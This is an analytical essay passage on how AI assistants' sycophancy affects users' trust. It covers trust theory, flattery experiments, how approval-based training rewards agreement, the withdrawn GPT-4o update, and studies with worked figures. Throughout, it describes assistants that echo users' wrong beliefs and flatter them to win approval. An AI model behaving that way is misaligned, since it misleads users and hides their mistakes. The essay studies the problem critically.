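The evidence for the asymmetry comes largely from an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some knew they were delegating to an automatic controller, while others believed the same controller was another operator. Participants who thought that others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but this made no difference to delegation to the known controller. Trust also predicted delegation to the known controller more strongly than to the supposed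 human. Lee and See relay the possible explanation that operators feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine.

That result supports only one side of the argument, that people care less about how they look to a machine. The other side, that the machine does not try to manage how it looks to people, was built into the experiment, since an identical controller ran the pump in both conditions. Nobody had reason to test that assumption in 2000.

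One study in the same paper came closer to testing a machine that responds to people. Rilling and colleagues (2002) scanned people's brains while they played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. When a computer partner responded cooperatively to the player's moves, only one of the two brain regions that had been active after successful cooperation with a human was active again. However, the computer was reacting to moves in a game, and the players gave it no opinions to agree with.

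Nearly all the automation in Lee and See's review receives no information about what its operator believes, so it cannot agree with the operator. A pump controller receives flow readings and settings, an autopilot receives a course, and a hazard alarm receives a signal from a sensor. An operator can give such machines instructions, but following an instruction is not agreeing with a belief. An alarm that fell silent because the operator felt sure that nothing was wrong would be broken. Lee and See's examples of what can degrade a machine's performance are bad weather and poor maintenance. The operator's trust affects how much the operator uses the machine, but not what the machine reports.

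### Computers that flattered before 2004

Evidence that people respond to flattery from a computer was nevertheless available. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996), which Lee and See cite, argues that people treat computers and other media much as they treat real people and places. The book draws on 35 studies, some of them on interfaces that flatter users.

A year later, Fogg and Nass (1997) reported an experiment with 41 participants in *Silicon sycophants*. Miura and Nittono, in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, describe the task as a guessing game. The participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions, then guessed. After a wrong guess, the participant typed in a new question to help the computer next time. One group then received compliments they understood to reflect the quality of their questions, which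 the experimenters called sincere praise. Another group received compliments they knew were unrelated to quality, which counted as flattery. A third group received generic feedback.

Compared with the generic group, people who received flattery were in a better mood and rated the performance, the interaction and the computer more highly. People who received sincere praise responded in much the same way. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person. The groups had only about 14 members each, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between flattery and sincere praise. The reported effects also concern mood and liking, not trust.

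Later results were mixed. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) summarises a 2004 experiment by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, in which only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from humans. These users tended to believe the computer was telling the truth, felt better and judged its performance more favourably. Most computer users in an informal survey had predicted the opposite, because they expected experience to make people see the computer as a mere tool.

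Miura and Nittono then used the guessing game with 60 students, keeping 50 in the analysis, and added a computer that mostly criticised. All the students knew that the feedback was random. On a 7-point scale of friendliness, the flattering computer averaged 4.61, almost the same as the 4.58 for one that displayed no messages, while the critical computer averaged 3.69. Flattery did leave people calmer. In their other experiment, a quiz with 72 students, the flattering computer scored lower than the silent one on qualities such as responsibility and prudence. Some students found its compliments hard to believe or irritating, and the researchers suspect that these students took the compliments for sarcasm. The messages did not change how often people went along with the computer's suggestions or requests in either experiment.

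By 2004 there was some reason to think that a flattering machine could gain people's goodwill, though the effect was unreliable, and little evidence that it could gain their trust. These findings did not contradict the symmetry argument. The computer in Fogg and Nass's flattery condition gave its compliments regardless of what the user did, which is why the experimenters could call them flattery, and it would have given the same ones to a user who hated them. The experiments showed that people can respond to a machine's praise as they respond to a person's, but not whether a machine could learn to praise people because they respond to it.

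### What later reviews could find

Researchers later catalogued the influences on trust in machines in more detail. Hancock and colleagues published a meta-analysis of trust in robots in 2011, Hoff and Bashir a framework for trust in automation in 2015, and Kaplan and colleagues a meta-analysis of trust in AI in 2021. Such catalogues sort influences largely by source. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, describes Hoff and Bashir's framework as dividing external factors, which belong to the task or the automated system, from internal ones.

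Agreement-seeking is hard to place in a division of this kind because it is a property of the system that appears only in combination with the user's beliefs. The same assistant can be accurate for a user who has the facts right and misleading for one who has them wrong. A catalogue could record it as a trait of the machine, such as a pleasant communication style, but that label would not distinguish it from ordinary politeness.

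A further limit of a meta-analysis is that it can estimate only the effects of what existing experiments varied, because it averages their results. Suppose that 50 experiments compare alarms that are right 95% of the time with alarms that are right 70% of the time, and none compares an alarm that defers to the operator's opinion with one that doesn't. A meta-analysis of these experiments would give a precise estimate of how reliability affects trust, but it couldn't estimate the effect of deference. This doesn't mean that deference has no effect. While researchers studied machines that could not defer, they had no experiments on deference to average.

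Experiments that vary agreement itself are recent. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, assigned 224 people to conversational agents that differed in praise and stance adaptation. A reviewer needs a good number of such studies to estimate the effect of agreement separately.

### Training on approval

Machines began to adjust to how people perceive them when developers started to train language models on human judgments of their answers. In a common version of this method, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that

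*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before.

This process can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the assistant. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one sides with the user, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. The formula then scores it higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the assistant's original odds of giving the agreeing answer by *e*^(0.2/*β*), where *β* is the weight of the penalty. If the original odds were even and *β* is 0.1, the new odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the assistant sides with the user 88% of the time.

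Raters do appear to prefer answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that, in human comparison data, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) describes the behaviour as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which is a fair description of what training rewards.

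The clearest public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the model with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the safeguards against sycophancy. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes OpenAI's statement that the default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it". Users' ratings thus helped to make the assistant more flattering, and their complaints then got the update withdrawn. No pump controller in the earlier research changed its behaviour because operators liked or disliked its manner.

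Withdrawing one update did not end the behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. The comparison measures approval rather than agreement-seeking as such, because it is not a counterfactual test.

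Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, tested how models responded when users pushed back. Some flattered the user in about 10% of responses and others in more than half. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to flatter more often than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Rozado suspects that developers' growing use of user feedback is the cause. The timing fits, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. All four are now old, and more recent models don't follow a single trend. Shapira and colleagues, for example, found a gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 in their tests.

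The symmetry argument's main premise is that how people perceive a machine doesn't influence what it does. Training on approval makes that premise false, but it doesn't fully restore the symmetry that Lee and See found between people, because the machine need not be aware of the influence, which usually comes from people other than the user. A colleague who flatters the boss is responding to that boss. When an assistant approves a bakery owner's forecast, its answer was shaped by the approval of raters and earlier users, and the owner may never rate anything.

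This arrangement also falls outside the one-to-one relationship that Mayer and colleagues set out to explain. The owner can look for the assistant's motives only within the conversation, but the assistant agrees because of what thousands of strangers preferred.

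## How agreement affects judgments of ability and performance

The bakery owner also has only the conversation to go on when judging whether the assistant assesses business plans well. The owner asked because they don't know how many customers to expect, but they do have an estimate, and an easy way to judge the assistant is to see whether its answers fit that estimate. An assistant that approves 500 customers a day then seems to understand the trade, while one that objects seems to have missed something.

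Treating agreement as a sign of ability is a sensible rule of thumb when an adviser is independent. People are right about many things, so an adviser who is usually right will often agree with them. The rule fails when an assistant's answers depend on the user's, because its agreement is then not independent evidence that it is right.

### What echoing does to the figures

Suppose a user asks an assistant a series of yes-or-no questions. The user's own answers are right 70% of the time, and the assistant's independent judgment is right 80% of the time. Assume also that their errors are independent, so the assistant is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the user gets wrong. With only two possible answers, the user and the assistant match when both are right or both are wrong:

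0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

Now let the assistant echo the user on a share *e* of the questions, picked at random, and use its own judgment on the rest. On the echoed questions it always matches the user and is right exactly as often as the user is. Therefore

match rate = *e* + 0.62(1 − *e*)

accuracy = 0.7*e* + 0.8(1 − *e*)

The chance that the user is right, given a match, is the share of questions on which both are right divided by the share on which they match:

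*P*(user right | match) = [0.7*e* + 0.56(1 − *e*)] / [*e* + 0.62(1 − *e*)]

This comes to 0.56/0.62 with no echoing, 0.63/0.81 when the assistant echoes half the time, and 0.7/1 when it always does.

| Questions echoed | Assistant matches user | Assistant is right | User is right, given a match | Match rate minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 80% | 90% | −18 points |
| 50% | 81% | 75% | 78% | +6 points |
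| 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% | +30 points |

A user who treats their own answers as correct will mistake the match rate for the assistant's accuracy, so the last column shows the user's calibration error. This user underrates the independent assistant by 18 points and overrates the pure echo by 30. At an echo rate of 37.5%, the two errors cancel and the user's estimate of about 76% is correct. Resolution, Lee and See's other measure, is worse because trust here falls as capability rises, so a user choosing among the three assistants would pick the least accurate.

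Echoing also distorts the user's confidence in their own answers. Someone used to an independent assistant can reasonably be 90% sure of an answer it confirms. After a pure echo, that confidence is 20 points too high, because the echo adds nothing to the user's initial 70%. When the half-echoing assistant disagrees, the user is still wrong 63% of the time (0.24/0.38), just as with the independent one, but it disagrees on only 19% of questions instead of 38%.

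A user who knew their own accuracy could detect the echoing. Even a perfect independent assistant would match this user on only 70% of questions, so a match rate of 81% would indicate echoing. But few people know how often they are right, and real errors are seldom independent. A user and an assistant may both have picked up the same popular misconception, which raises the match rate without any echoing. Assistants also don't echo at random. Bhalla and Gligorić found that models generally deferred more when the user sounded more certain. The example therefore shows the direction of the error in the user's judgment, but the size of that error will vary.

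### Agreement with accuracy held constant

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge a machine-learning model by how often it agrees with them. They asked 301 people to predict, from records of real speed dates, whether one person wanted to see the other again. Participants made a guess, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. Lu and Yin set the model's predictions to match the usual human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, while keeping the model's accuracy at 70% throughout. Participants were not told which predictions were correct.

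The more the model agreed with participants, the more accurate, competent and reliable they thought it was, and the more they trusted it. They also relied on it more in ten further cases, where every group saw identical predictions. Among people whose first guess differed from the model's, the high-agreement group switched to the model's answer more often than the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. Higher agreement increased reliance on the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

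In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin disclosed the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases. After that, the model's earlier agreement with participants had no significant effect on how much they relied on it. But when the disclosed accuracy was 80%, participants still considered the model more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more.

Lu and Yin's model did not receive the participants' answers, so it was not agreement-seeking. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) tested something closer to agreement-seeking, because the advice depended on what the participant had just answered. Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested within three years. For ten hard cases, the researchers had two similarly accurate algorithms that gave opposite answers. After each participant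 made a prediction, the researchers showed whichever answer would bring the total agreement to one, five or nine cases out of ten.

Here agreement had little effect on trust or reliance. It made participants more confident in their own predictions only when they received no feedback on outcomes. Two features of the design may explain the weak result for trust. Fogliato and colleagues told participants beforehand that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them a reason to trust it regardless of agreement. They also varied agreement on cases where people tend to be unsure, and people who are guessing have no firm belief to judge the algorithm against. The second explanation is only partly convincing, since participants rated their certainty at 3.5 out of 5 on the hard cases and 3.9 on the easy ones.

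### Advice that users cannot judge

Both experiments used predictions alone. A chatbot also explains, suggests and writes code, which gives the user more to judge it by but also more ways to make mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning debug two machine-learning programs, each containing four planted errors. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, with the order and pairing varied.

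A separate language model inferred the student's misconceptions from each question and passed them to whichever chatbot was answering. The researchers instructed one chatbot to support the student's beliefs. The other had no such instruction and tended to correct the misconceptions. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it.

Bo and colleagues scored the repaired programs on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the performance of a program with every planted error fixed. Students gained 49.3% on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant. Students asked both chatbots misconceived questions at similar rates and relied on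 both to a similar extent. But they were over-relying on unhelpful answers for 47% of their working time with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other.

The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The two chatbots did not differ significantly in how many correct beliefs students ended up with, but only the less sycophantic one brought students' confidence closer to the facts, mainly by weakening or reversing wrong beliefs. This resembles the worked example, where an echo leaves the user's answers unchanged and removes a reason to doubt them.

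Despite this, students rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness and reliability, and 17 of the 24 noticed no sycophancy. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. Still, similar ratings are a weaker result than the yardstick account predicts, which is higher ratings for the sycophantic chatbot. The students' ratings were nevertheless poorly calibrated, because the two chatbots performed very differently.

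The students could see their program's test scores, and they reported more improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot. Several thought they had caused the difference themselves. One blamed their poor result on having asked uninformed questions, and another thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. In both trust models, a bad outcome lowers trust only if the trustor connects it with the trustee, and when an assistant follows the user's lead, the user is an obvious person to blame.

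One student told the less sycophantic chatbot that the program was not overfitting, which means learning the training data so closely that it handles new data poorly. Overfitting was one of the planted errors, and the chatbot corrected the student. The student ignored the correction, still believed that overfitting might not be the problem, and then gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability.

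Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their study design probably exaggerated the difference between the chatbots. The step that listed misconceptions made the less sycophantic chatbot more corrective than an ordinary one, and the researchers encouraged students to start with their own theories, which not everyone does.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini without instructions, as a baseline, and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On general-knowledge questions with no opinion from the user, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%. On a different set of questions, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong or alternative answer, the objective version finished with 82% correct, the baseline 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

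In their first study, 200 Americans each discussed three policy proposals with one version of the chatbot. The proposals were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether they had trusted the chatbot's information and reasoning. The objective version averaged 3.73 and the baseline, an ordinary chatbot, averaged 4.26, so being less agreeable lowered trust. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the baseline on trust, respect or satisfaction, perhaps because the baseline was already agreeable enough. It sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral. However, Cheng and colleagues compared more and less sycophantic assistants and found higher trust in the performance of the more sycophantic ones.

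The objective version differed in tone as well as candour, because its instructions told it to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. After adjustment, participants rated it 0.78 points below the baseline on respect and 0.52 points below on trust, so some of the lost trust may reflect a dislike of its tone. Naveed and Fain say that they cannot separate the effects of tone and candour. They also measured accuracy and trust on different tasks, so they did not observe anyone preferring a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had no way to find out which version was more reliable, because a discussion of the four-day week has no correct answers to check against.

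Naveed and Fain's second study, with 198 other people, used a task in which advice could affect a measured result. Participants drafted two complaint emails, revised them after feedback from one of the four versions, and received a score from 0 to 5 from an AI grader. Drafts improved by about 0.3 points on average, with no significant difference between versions, although people using the objective version added more words (14.7 on average, against 8.9 for the baseline). The disliked version therefore gave no detectable advantage on an easy task. Because they did not ask these participants about trust, the study cannot show whether useful criticism would have led people to trust that version more.

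### When users notice the echo

Agreement can also lower trust. In an early experiment reported in *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version customised to agree with whatever they said. Participants gave a first answer, consulted the chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two. Of those given standard ChatGPT, 94% used it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 58% of those given the agreeing version.

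Carro revealed the correct answers to half of each group as they went along. Among users of the agreeing version, self-reported trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers (*p* = 0.0016) but not for those who didn't (*p* = 0.26). This fits the yardstick account, since a correct answer replaces the user's belief as the standard. It also helps explain why Carro's result differs from Bo's and Naveed's. A participant who has just learned the month of Napoleon's death knows that the chatbot was wrong to confirm a different one. A student with a disappointing test score doesn't know which piece of advice caused it, and a participant discussing plastic bans is shown no correct answer. Jones and colleagues similarly found that people followed a consistently wrong assistant far less once they could see the right answers.

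The ability to check facts does not fully explain distrust of the agreeing chatbot, however. Sixteen people who never saw the correct answers followed it on all three questions, yet fifteen of them called it unreliable or inaccurate, and twelve gave its tendency to agree with them as the reason. Carro concludes that agreement itself, and not only error, produces distrust. These participants may have noticed what the worked example calls a match rate that is too good to be true, since people who know they are guessing have reason to be suspicious when a chatbot confirms every guess. Following a chatbot that repeats your answer just means keeping your answer, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they trusted it.

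Carro describes the chatbot's agreement as highly exaggerated, and excluded participants whose chatbot had slipped into giving accurate answers. The remaining participants therefore saw more blatant sycophancy than most everyday assistants show.

Some users may also take milder agreement into account when judging an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic chatbot, which users rated less useful than the ordinary one.

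Although the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, it improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations and brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a certain amount of agreement and discount it. In the worked example, a user who knew that the assistant echoes users half the time would take its agreement to mean that their answer was 78% likely to be right, instead of 90%, and would still learn from its objections. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings, which suggests that discounting improves with practice. Bo and colleagues likewise found that sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of frequent chatbot users, although they were no more likely to notice it. However, usefulness is not the same as trust, and users can discount only as much agreement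 as they expect.

A sharper test would vary agreement and correctness separately, one answer at a time. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a plan for such an experiment with 800 Americans. After answering a multiple-choice question, each participant sees an AI answer that may be right or wrong and may or may not match theirs, and estimates the chance that it is right. Some learn the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, others afterwards. If people judge the AI's answer by their own beliefs, they should rate a wrong answer higher when it agrees with them than when it doesn't, and the difference should be smaller among participants who already know the correct answer.

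### Whether agreement-seeking is simply low ability

The echoing assistant in the example gives more wrong answers than the independent one, which makes it a worse adviser. Both trust models already have a factor for this, ability in one and performance in the other, so a special theory might seem unnecessary.

But low accuracy determines how much trust an assistant deserves, while the models are meant to explain how much it gets, which depends on how able it seems to the user. Suppose two assistants are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. One answers independently and matches the user on 58% of them (0.49 + 0.09). The other repeats the user's answers and matches on 100%. A user without an answer key will think the second is far more able. An incompetent assistant's errors tend to show up as disagreements with a user who is usually right, but errors caused by agreement-seeking stay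 hidden because they match the user's own answers.

The assistant also probably doesn't lack ability in Mayer and colleagues' sense of skill. Naveed and Fain's four versions had about the same knowledge when no user was pressing them. Bo's sycophantic chatbot scored 82% on college-level computer science questions, and the other chatbot scored 80%. An employee who sees that the boss's forecast is wrong but approves it anyway is not incompetent. Such cases fit more easily under Lee and See's concept of performance, which concerns what the automation does, whatever the cause.

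Even so, the problem is worse than an overall performance figure shows. When the assistant in the example goes from no echoing to constant echoing, its overall accuracy drops only from 80% to 70%. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 100% on questions the user has right, but falls from 80% to zero on questions the user has wrong, where advice could help. If the user were an expert who is right 95% of the time, constant echoing would be 95% accurate, which is better than the assistant's own judgment, but it would still never correct a mistake.

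## Whether flattery counterfeits benevolence and purpose

An adviser who could correct a user's mistake but lets it pass seems to lack concern for the user rather than skill. Yet the user can mistake this behaviour for concern. A bakery owner told that they have a rare gift for business and that their forecast is reasonable may conclude that the assistant is on their side. Being on the user's side is roughly what Mayer and colleagues mean by benevolence, and what Lee and See mean by purpose in the broader of their two senses.

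The idea that flattery imitates goodwill goes back at least to Aristotle, who says in the *Rhetoric* that people enjoy flattery because a flatterer seems to be an admirer and a friend. Mayer and colleagues note in a footnote that Aristotle anticipated their three factors in the same work. He says listeners judge a speaker by intelligence, character and goodwill, which correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence. He also describes friendly feeling as wishing someone what you believe to be good, for their sake and not your own, which is very close to Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition of benevolence.

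The argument that agreement-seeking counterfeits benevolence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Benevolence is wanting the trustor's good, apart from any gain to oneself.
2. Affirmation, such as praise or agreement, is ordinarily evidence of benevolence.
3. An agreement-seeking assistant affirms people in pursuit of their approval.
4. Users therefore receive the evidence of benevolence without the benevolence.

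If the argument is sound, the existing factors already explain why flattery gains trust. Flattery would raise perceived benevolence much as a forged reference raises perceived ability.

### How much affirmation reveals

People often affirm each other without regard to merit. Shen, Earl and Albarracin (2025), in *Enhancing Others Through Information Selection*, report seven experiments in which 3,117 participants chose whether to tell test takers that their test was valid or invalid. Participants were more likely to say it was valid when the test taker had done well, and invalid when the test taker had done badly. Kindness or a wish to avoid awkwardness could explain this. In either case, the message depended on what would please the test taker, so it was a poor guide to the test's quality.

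Affirmation may still be evidence of goodwill, but its strength depends on how many advisers are flatterers. Suppose advisers either praise or criticise each draft a writer shows them. Well-meaning advisers praise 50% of drafts, indifferent ones 30% and flatterers 95%. If there were no flatterers and the other two types were equally common, a writer who received praise could be 63% sure that the adviser meant well, up from 50%. The table assumes instead that 20% of advisers are flatterers, that the rest are evenly divided between the other two types, and that an adviser judges each draft separately.

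| What the writer has seen from one adviser | Well-meaning | Indifferent | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Praise for one draft | 39% | 24% | 37% |
| Praise for two drafts | 32% | 11% | 57% |
| Criticism of one draft, praise for another | 52% | 43% | 5% |

With these invented figures, the writer learns almost nothing about goodwill from praise for one draft, and praise for a second draft makes flattery the most likely explanation. The best evidence of goodwill is a mixture of praise and criticism, because flatterers rarely criticise.

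According to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, people who feign agreement with somebody powerful can avoid suspicion by agreeing on important issues and disagreeing on minor ones. Effective flattery is also specific and restrained, and it praises qualities that the target wants approval for but is not fully confident about.

Plutarch described a more devious version in *How to know a flatterer from a friend*, an essay from around the end of the first century. An Athenian hanger-on named Himerius scolded one of the worst misers in the city for being careless with money, and said he feared the miser and his children would end up begging. Plutarch thought such flatterers accuse people of the opposite of their real faults. An assistant does much the same if it tells the bakery owner they are too cautious when their forecast is three times too high. Criticism is therefore good evidence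 of goodwill only if it addresses a real fault.

Plutarch's "How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend" explains why flatterers can pass as friends. Friendship usually grows out of similar temperaments and tastes, and flatterers, who have no settled character, take on the character of whoever they are with. Mayer and colleagues likewise expected an employee to see more benevolence in a supervisor with similar attitudes. An AI assistant can produce that similarity with every user by adapting its stance to theirs.

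### A flatterer that wants nothing

The premise about pursuing approval is harder to apply to an assistant than to Himerius, who presumably wanted a meal. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, the psychologist Roos Vonk defines ingratiation as behaviour people engage in to be liked, so whether an act counts depends on its motive. Helping a friend study is ingratiation if you do it hoping to borrow the friend's car, but otherwise it is just helpfulness. An assistant that wants nothing can't ingratiate itself in this sense, and it has no selfish motive to disguise as a kind one.

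Lee and See saw that automation's lack of intentions was a particular problem for purpose. Loyalty, benevolence and value congruence, which they call the most fundamental elements of trust between people, all depend on what the trustee intends. Mayer and colleagues require only that the trustee be perceived as having volition, so a user can still trust an assistant because it seems to care.

But an assistant that wants nothing lacks benevolence whether it flatters or not. The critical assistant that warns the owner about the forecast doesn't care about the owner either. If counterfeiting benevolence means appearing to have it without having it, then every courteous assistant counterfeits it, and the argument isn't specific to agreement-seeking.

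Replacing the motive with a causal history can repair the argument. Some orchids resemble female bees so closely that male bees try to mate with them and carry away their pollen. The orchids evolved this appearance because it attracted bees, not because they wished to deceive them. An assistant's praise can have a similar history. Raters and users approved of affirming answers, and developers' training made such answers more common, whether or not they helped anyone.

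On this version, an agreement-seeking assistant lacks a dependable connection between affirming users and serving their interests. The plain critic has that connection at least in part, because its approval depends on whether the plan is sound. A system can have or lack the connection without having wants, so the repaired argument distinguishes the two assistants without assuming that either has a mind.

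Even human flattery doesn't require deliberate pretence. Vonk notes that people often ingratiate themselves without being aware of it. Fradera (2016), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a study of company directors who were about to meet another director they hoped to win over. Beforehand, they thought about that director in ways that made them like the person more, and this made their flattery more convincing. They may have genuinely liked the other director, even though they had brought this about for their own advantage.

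In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book IV, chapter 6), Aristotle describes people who praise everything and oppose nothing because they think they should never cause anyone pain. He calls them obsequious if they have no further aim, and flatterers if they do it for money or what money can buy. An assistant with nothing to gain is more like the obsequious person than the flatterer.

Because Mayer and colleagues' definition of benevolence mentions a profit motive, it casts doubt on someone who flatters for money. An obsequious person has no such motive, but falls short of benevolence by aiming at the other person's pleasure instead of their good. Aristotle contrasts the obsequious person with a better companion, who also prefers to please but won't go along with anything harmful and will cause a little pain now for a large benefit later.

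### The motive to lie

Both trust models draw on a simpler test of a trustee's intentions, namely whether the trustee has a motivation to lie. In their Yale persuasion studies, Hovland, Janis and Kelley (1953) found that a speaker's credibility depended on expertise and trustworthiness, and they used this test to assess trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues connect a motivation to lie with low benevolence. Lee and See place this motivation under purpose and use it to explain value congruence.

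Checking what a speaker stands to gain works reasonably well on a salesperson, whose commission is a reason for caution. But a user who applies this test to an assistant will find no commission, no job to protect and no favour to ask. The assistant may therefore seem more trustworthy than a colleague who gives the same flattering answer. The test misses the pressure on the assistant to flatter, which came from its training.

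One way to adapt the test to an assistant is to compare the scores it would have received in training. If *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer, the pressure towards a flattering falsehood is

*r*(agreeable falsehood) − *r*(unwelcome truth)

When the difference is positive, training favours the falsehood, even though the assistant neither wants the score nor gains anything from it. Sharma and colleagues found that reward models sometimes score answers this way. Developers can calculate the difference for any pair of answers, but users, who most need this test, can't apply it because they can't see the difference.

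The test has a second weakness, which applies to humans too. A motivation to lie is a plausible sign of low benevolence when the lie would profit the liar, but people can also lie out of kindness. Vonk's example is a colleague with a terrible new hairdo. A person who didn't care about the colleague's feelings would have less reason to keep quiet or pretend to like it.

Trustors may therefore see an assistant as benevolent because they suspect it of softening the truth. They might conclude that it means well and still not believe its compliments. They would judge whether it seems authentic separately, as part of its integrity.

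### Whose purpose the flattery serves

If automation embodies its designers' intentions, as Lee and See argue, users can look for benevolence in the people who made it. Whether operators see a good purpose in a machine often depends on whether somebody has told them what its designers meant it to do. In an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust in that purpose. Faith came early, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Rempel and colleagues proposed in 1985 for close relationships.

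Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the trustor can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two people interact. An assistant could shorten this process considerably. Its user has often read that it is a helpful assistant before typing anything, and its first reply may already contain praise and agreement. Rehani and colleagues found that onlookers who see excitement in a chatbot also tend to see empathy in it, so impressions that take months to form about a mentor might form within minutes about an assistant. However, Mayer and colleagues would presumably not count one warm reply as meaningful evidence of benevolence.

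Designers don't necessarily intend the flattery. In the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, the assistant reflected what the company had rewarded in training, which was different from what it had intended.

Flattery is hard to fault under Lee and See's strict definition of purpose, which is whether people are using the automation as its designers intended. A bakery owner who asks for business advice is using the assistant as intended, so nothing is wrong by this definition, even though the owner gets a flattering answer that the designers say they don't want. Purpose in the broader sense, a positive orientation towards the user, does cover the problem, but the user then has to decide whether the orientation that matters is the assistant's, which may not have one, or the company's.

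A company can also benefit from flattery it didn't intend, since people who enjoy a conversation may come back and pay for more. But making a profit does not rule out benevolence. Mayer and colleagues' definition requires the trustee to have some reason to do the trustor good "aside from" a profit motive. A dentist who earns a fee may still want the patient to have healthy teeth.

The two motives are easiest to tell apart when they conflict, as when a dentist advises a patient against an expensive crown they don't need. The equivalent for an AI company is choosing a candid answer over one that gets better ratings. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is only weak evidence of such a choice, because users were complaining and the flattery had become bad for business.

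The purpose factor applies more easily when designers do want their product to flatter. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot to make lonely people feel admired so that they keep subscribing. According to Lee and See, people who know a designer's intent tend to trust the machine to achieve the goals it was designed for. Subscribers who knew the company's intent would trust the chatbot to make them feel admired but have no reason to ask it whether their business plan is any good. Users who did not know could mistake the admiration for concern.

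### What people want and what is good for them

An obvious objection is that flattery may be benevolent. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, providing one gives them what they want, and it seems presumptuous to insist that something else would be better for them. The trust literature partly supports this objection. Among the precedents for benevolence, Mayer and colleagues cite a 1975 suggestion that trust in a leader depends partly on how relevant the leader's behaviour is to a person's "needs and desires", as if the two went together. Lee and See's summary of benevolence as aligned intentions and motivations is also compatible with the objection.

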